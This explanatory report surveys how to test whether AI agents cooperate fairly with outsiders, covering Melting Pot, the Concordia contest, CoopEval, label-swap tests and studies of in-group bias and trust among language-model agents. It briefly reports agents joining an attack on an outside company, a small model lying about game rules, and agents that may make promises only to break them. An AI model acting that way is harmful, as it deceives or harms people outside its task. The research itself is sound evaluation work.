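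Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that shared reward between players. In a stag hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but performed closer to random play in the test scenarios. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

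Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents and leaves out what the background population earns. The agent in the opening table would therefore score better with outsiders than with its own group. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background population's reward, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. In their tests, this reward was usually higher alongside prosocial agents. A designer who wants broad cooperation should give it at least as much weight as the main score.

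The log should also record separately how an agent treats familiar and unfamiliar partners. Scenarios typically mix the two, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, so a group average can hide how an agent treats each kind. The log can show whom an agent fines, but it can't split cleaning by partner because cleaning helps everyone at once.

Some of the people affected may not be players. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation had joined in an attack on an outside company.

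### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the surrounding code, such as prompts and memory.

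The agents acted in five kinds of story. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played a series of small dilemmas. The final round used new scenarios and partners, in both resident and visitor mode. Most partners offered a chance of mutual gain, but some did not, so unconditional cooperation was risky.

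The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a "rational" baseline agent. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion.

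Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final round. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios, the kind of problem held-out partners are meant to reveal.

The low average is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger than Gemma 2. The final round also had only 14 scenarios, all in text. And because nobody trained the model's weights, the contest can't show whether one matching scheme leads agents to treat strangers better than another.

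### CoopEval

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, tests how much cooperation depends on the rules of the interaction. It pairs six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination. They play four social dilemmas, and each model is told to maximise its own points. The benchmark rescales payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

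| Rules | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, with their recent record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players can see. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. The models themselves proposed and voted on the terms of both.

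In one-shot games, nearly all the models defected almost every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas. Keeping the same partner raised the average payoff to 0.59, but the payoff was much lower when partners changed, even though the models could see what their new partners had recently done. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, although in theory a detailed enough record can sustain full cooperation. Good results with a regular partner are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will treat a series of new partners.

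The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more. With repeated games, the average payoff rises to 0.99 because the population contains more of the models that do well together, although no model has changed how it treats any other. GPT-4o would earn only 0.64 in that final population, partly because it sometimes chooses moves at random. A designer who copies successful agents could see a similar rise and mistake it for broader cooperation. Testing every agent with a fixed set of outsiders, before and after selection, would show whether the agents had become more cooperative.

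### Swapping labels

If an agent treats outsiders worse than insiders, it may be reacting to who they are or to how they behave. To find out, the designer can show each partner's policy under both labels. For the agent in the opening table, the result might be:

| Partner's policy comes from | Labelled as an insider | Labelled as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own run | 96% | 20% |
| Another run | 90% | 8% |

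Changing only the label lowers cooperation by 76 points for the first policy and 82 for the second, an average of 79. Changing only the policy lowers it by 6 or 12 points, depending on the label, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the 88-point gap between insiders and outsiders, so this agent reacts mostly to the label. If the label had made little difference, the designer would look for clashing habits or for other clues to the partner's identity, such as writing style.

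The designer should also include partners with no label and partners with a made-up label. Without them, the designer cannot tell whether the agent favours insiders, penalises outsiders, or both.

Labels that describe the partner as a copy of the agent need separate treatment because they indicate how the partner will decide. Two copies of a model facing the same choice will probably choose alike, which could give them a reason to cooperate even without favouritism. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) argues that agents running on the same model should not treat their decisions as independent, and provides a set of tests based on this idea. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models' contributions to a repeated public goods game changed when they were told they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent".

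### In-group bias in language-model agents

Language models can favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, from January 2026, adapts the minimal-group experiment, in which psychologists divide people arbitrarily and ask them to share out rewards. It randomly assigned 64 agents to two groups. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others. Option 7 was roughly neutral. When the recipients came from different groups, lower-numbered options favoured the agent's own group.

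| Cost to the other group of each point gained by the agent's own | Average choice, other group made up of agents | Average choice, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.1. The agents therefore clearly favoured their own group over other agents, but not over humans. Their bias against other agents also grew as the trials went on. The human group existed only in the instructions, and no people took part. The bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

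The paper attributes the favouritism to patterns that models learn from human social data, and its absence towards humans to a separate learned norm. On this account, the norm suppresses the favouritism without removing it, and only when the agent believes it is dealing with a person. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, because the experiment did not vary the models' training data.

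The agents could not keep any points, so they lost nothing by favouring their group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how much this matters with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. With GPT-4.1 mini, the group labels alone produced a gap of 6.2 points when the agent could keep nothing, but only 1.8 when it could keep some. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect, the typical gap fell from about 6 points to about 2.

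The effect of past interactions followed the opposite pattern. For GPT-4.1 mini, a record of ten earlier rounds widened the gap by 0.4 points when giving was free and by 3.8 when it had a cost. The agents also favoured strangers who had their group's label but did not appear in the record. When Chen wrote a false record in which the groups had treated each other equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the record showed an agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent also favoured the other group.

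Chen concludes that the agents were mostly copying what they had seen their group do. An individual's record could override this tendency. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Some of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no favouritism in these games and nearly always divided the points evenly, even after ten rounds with their group. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted record of two hostile groups. A model can pass a label test with one history and fail it with another, so the test should vary what the agent has seen of each group. It should also require the agent to give up reward to help.

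### Whose answers agents accept

Group labels also affect which answers agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. Across nine tasks, the models switched to it this often:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% |
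| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% |

The colours were arbitrary, yet they produced the strongest rejection of outsiders. Results for the human majority did not differ significantly from those for the unlabelled majority, so the models showed more trust in AI majorities but no clear distrust of humans.

Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models don't apply the usual outsider penalty to humans. Alignment training rewards models for deferring to people, which may cancel out the penalty. The models may also treat unlabelled participants as human by default, in which case the human and unlabelled conditions are nearly the same. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the figure for the unlabelled condition to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects, though small effects remained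 for the colour groups.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped agents by persona, a short description of the person an agent should play. Each agent answered a question alone and then saw answers from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. Even when both of those answers were wrong, agents that had started with the correct answer were more likely to switch to the similar persona's answer than to the other agent's. The bias grew with similarity and nearly disappeared when Lei and colleagues hid the personas.

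The bias was also stronger on subjects where GPT-4o did worse on its own. Lei and colleagues suggest that agents use identity as a shortcut when a question is too hard for them. Telling agents to judge arguments only on their logic worked better than two more complicated remedies. This instruction is useful in deployment, but the designer should also test agents without it, since another user may leave it out.

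These two studies measure trust, and their agents gave up nothing to help others. The results could still matter for cooperation where agents rely on gossip. An agent that readily believes members of its own group may accept their false report that an outsider defected, and then withhold help from that outsider.

Labels can also harm cooperation when all agents have the same goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. Showing the agents each other's model family reduced the success rate from 96% to 81%. Factions formed in all 24 experiments with visible labels, whether the labels were true or false, and in none of the 12 without them. No agent could gain by favouring its own family, so these were failures of coordination, and they do not show whether the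 agents would have exploited outsiders.

None of these studies shows that matching during training causes in-group bias, because none compares models trained under different matching schemes. The bias could also come from human text, alignment training or the examples in a prompt. To test this, a designer could train copies of one base model under two matching schemes and give each copy the same label swap before and after training. If only one scheme widened the gap between labels across several separate runs, that would be good evidence that matching was responsible.

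### Trials with people

Even a varied set of artificial partners may not respond to an agent as people do. The human trials described earlier mostly tested coordination, but testing willingness to cooperate requires a social dilemma.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot or another person. A single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and messages before every round added less than one percentage point. Once players could communicate, people cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with another person, though they used different strategies. Players almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

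Communication can affect cooperation more than the change of partner the designer wants to study, so the agents being compared need the same opportunity to communicate. A condition in which people play with each other provides a baseline. The designer should score what each side does, since an agent could learn to make reassuring promises and then break them.

Each side's beliefs about the other also matter. The designer could tell the agent that its partner is human in half of the games and tell it nothing in the other half. If the agent treats people well only when it knows they are human, it may treat them badly whenever they act through software that hides who they are. The designer can vary what the people know in the same way.

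Such trials need about 80 people per condition to reliably distinguish a cooperation rate of 80% from one of 60%, if each person provides a single independent result. Extra rounds with the same person add less information than extra people, because one person's choices tend to be similar. The main results should include people's earnings as well as the agent's, for the same reason as in the opening table.

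### Checking that the agent is not simply exploitable

An unconditional cooperator would do very well in most of the tests so far because it helps every outsider, ignores labels and raises people's earnings. But it also rewards anyone who defects against it, so the last test is to freeze the agent and train a new, selfish partner against it.

Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. In a long game with b = 3 and c = 1, Wolfe and Plotkin's condition implies that a selfish partner does best by cooperating if g is below two-thirds and by defecting if g is above it.

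| Chance g of forgiving a defection | Best selfish response | Selfish partner earns | Agent earns | Agent earns against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | Defect | 2.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | Defect | 3 | −1 | −1 |

At g = 0.6, a selfish learner would eventually cooperate, so the agent would pass this test. But the agent would still lose 0.6 a round to a partner that always defects, so the scripted defector is also needed. Never forgiving would avoid that loss, but a single mistake could then cause long runs of retaliation. Setting g to around 0.3 lets cooperation recover without making defection worthwhile.

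Real agents have no single setting for forgiveness, so the designer has to look for their weaknesses by training other agents to exploit them, and this can fail. Leibo and colleagues trained exploiters on individual Melting Pot scenarios for up to a billion steps, and some still scored lower than agents that had never seen those scenarios. In some competitive games, the bots were too strong for the exploiters to learn to beat them. In Cleanup and Harvest, the exploiters were too selfish to do well.

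One exploiter's failure is therefore only weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited. The evidence is stronger if several exploiters with different starting points all fail, especially if one begins as a copy of the agent and already knows how to play. When the agent uses language, the exploiters should be able to send messages too, because some exploits depend on them, as when the small model lied about the rules of rock, paper, scissors.

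Once a designer has used the results to change an agent, the same partners no longer provide an independent test. The agent may have improved only with them, as some of the Concordia contestants' agents seem to have done. It is safer to divide the scripts, training runs and human participants into two sets at the start, use one during development, and keep the other for a single final test.
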